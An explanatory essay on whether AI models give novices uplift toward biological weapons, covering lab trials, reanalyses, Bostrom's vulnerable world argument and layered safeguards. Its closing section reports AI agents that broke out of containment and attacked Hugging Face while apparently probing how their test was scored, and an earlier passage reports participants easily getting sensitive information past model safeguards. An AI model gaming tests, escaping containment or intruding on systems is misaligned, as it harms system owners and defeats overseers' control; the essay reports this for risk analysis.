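By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but METR (2026) notes that it remained unclear whether a novice could turn such advice into laboratory work. In the largest test so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without some of the usual safety filters.

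The participants worked alone in four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus. Assessors judged the results without knowing which group they came from. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further before failing. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people completed the core tasks that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them. The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge effect from 2025 models, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

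The success rates were lower than experts and forecasters had predicted. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, respondents predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would succeed.

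*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that the models had often given bad advice. This may explain some of the failures that seemed to show that a chatbot can't teach tacit skills, the practical know-how that people learn by doing. For one task, the original analysis suggested that 56 people in the AI group had made the right preparatory choice on a computer, and only 12 of them finished. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used choices that could have worked, so the success rate for the practical part could have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%.

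People who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory, so 41% is probably too high for everyone else. Still, the reanalysis weakens the claim that practical skill was the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, so the same trial today could well show a larger benefit.

AI has already helped novices substantially with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and computer tasks related to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Almost 90% of participants said they had little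 difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The two results are compatible. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. But an attacker needs both, and better planning could still raise his chance of success.

Newer evidence is thin. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with the Chinese model Kimi K3 in a trial of novices planning an attack, and concludes that neither gave them material help. But the trial was too small to give a statistically significant result, and one unusual participant strongly influenced it. The laboratory trials Reflection has begun for more capable models should be more informative.

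A different danger is that future attackers may need less practical skill because a model can direct automated equipment. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much simulated laboratory work GPT-6.2 Astra could do by itself, using harmless organisms. A simulation leaves out many things that go wrong in a real laboratory, but it tests that danger better than another quiz would.

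Observed cases point to people with more training than the novices in these trials. Anthropic's September report included five biological cases, all involving researchers, according to FOX Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. In one, Claude's safeguards blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a virus more harmful. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the cases don't establish that anyone intended to build a weapon, and they show how hard it is to separate dangerous work from legitimate science. Trials with novices are also a poor guide to what AI could do for an expert.

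### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the general argument for worrying about such attacks in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from simple materials. Governments can't watch everyone, and among billions of people some would want to use such a bomb.

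Suppose that one person in a million would use such a weapon if they could make it. If 1,000 people could make it, there is about a 0.1% chance that at least one of them would use it. If 100 million could, an attack is almost certain and we should expect about 100 attackers, even though the average person is no more willing to use it.

Bostrom considers much stronger policing and global government as possible solutions, and he accepts that both could be abused. He also suggests slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

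His argument describes what would follow from a black ball and doesn't show that AI is one. The main reply is that knowledge alone doesn't produce a biological weapon. An attacker also needs materials and practical skill, and public health services can respond after a release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has five independent steps and a novice has a 30% chance of completing each. The novice succeeds about once in 400 attempts. If AI raises his chance on two steps to 90%, he succeeds about once in 46. But if suppliers check their customers well enough to cut his chance of getting materials from 30% to 3%, he is back to about once in 460.

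So one strong barrier can cancel a lot of help with the others, but only while it stays strong. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that practical skill is weaker protection than people assume. It distinguishes routine laboratory work, which a beginner can learn in weeks or months, from expert judgement, which takes years, and claims that the simplest forms of misuse need only the routine skills. Its case relies mainly on experience in laboratories rather than on a trial. Most of Hong and colleagues' novices did not succeed within eight weeks, but a determined attacker could take longer.

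Jia and colleagues also point out that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022. This supports their claim that many people can learn the skills, but also suggests that very few people who have them want to commit mass murder. AI could be most dangerous if it gives the skills to someone who already has the intention.

Public health is the last barrier. If each infected person infects three others, the sixth round of infection after the first case has 729 new cases and the eighth has 6,561, so detecting the outbreak two rounds earlier leaves a problem one-ninth the size. AI may help with detection too, since Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) describes its growing role in disease surveillance. The outbreak shrinks if isolation, vaccines or treatment bring the average number of people each case infects below one. But detection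 can't undo infections that have already happened, and a new vaccine takes time to make and distribute.

These barriers make Bostrom's argument less alarming for a lone novice than for a state. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that similarly concludes that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that a state can usually get both, so other countries have to deter it. The reply to Bostrom is convincing about most would-be attackers today. It is much less reassuring about the few who have training, time and laboratory access, because a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

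### AI agents without a criminal customer

The OpenAI agents involved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had no criminal customer. METR's investigation found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test they were taking was scored.

The agents had no use for a ransom, so a bank or exchange could not have stopped them by blocking a payment, and the threat of prison could not have deterred them. Defenders had to rely on containing the agents, which failed, and on noticing what they were doing and fixing the flaws they could exploit.

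The incident shows that AI agents can carry out a large break-in that isn't meant to make money, and a person who wanted only destruction could try to use similar agents. It is weaker evidence about deliberate misuse. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the incident doesn't show how many people would give agents a harmful goal, or how often safeguards would stop them. It also doesn't show that agents could keep up a campaign against a well-defended target for months.
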